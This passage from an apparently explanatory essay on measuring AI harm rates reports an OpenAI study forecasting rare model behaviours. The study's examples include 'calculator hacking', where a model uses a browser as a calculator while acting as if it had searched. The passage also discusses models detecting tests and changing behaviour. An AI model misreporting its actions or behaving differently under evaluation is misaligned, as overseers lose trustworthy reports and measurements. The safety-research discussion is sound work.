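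OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is very good for a forecast of rare behavior, but occasional errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were better for most behaviors whose rates changed substantially.

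Realistic prompts also remove the most obvious clues that a model is being tested, making it harder for the model to detect a test and change its behavior. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of traditional evaluations. These similar rates don't prove that the model behaves identically in real and simulated conversations.

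OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion replies a day, a harm slightly rarer than that would still occur almost 5,000 times a day.

### Measurement in place of a training guarantee

Measurement can do better than any of the theorems at bounding an average harm rate over known traffic. If a developer samples 3 million replies to representative prompts and none is harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the overall harm rate is below one in a million. That sample is only a little over twice the number of conversations that Williams and colleagues analyzed. Getting the same limit from a bound on average reward could take trillions of preference pairs.

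The judge would have to be very good, though its two kinds of error have different effects. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, people have about 300 flagged replies to check, which is manageable. If it misses half of all harmful replies, the limit doubles to two in a million. If it never recognizes some kind of harm, the test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

The other condition is that future prompts resemble past ones. Capping the probability ratios of prompts limits harm in the same way as capping those of responses does under a tuned policy. If no prompt becomes more than 100 times as common as it was in the test traffic, the overall harm rate can rise at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. A billion replies a day would then include up to 100,000 harmful ones. The ratio has no cap for a prompt that an attacker invents after the test.
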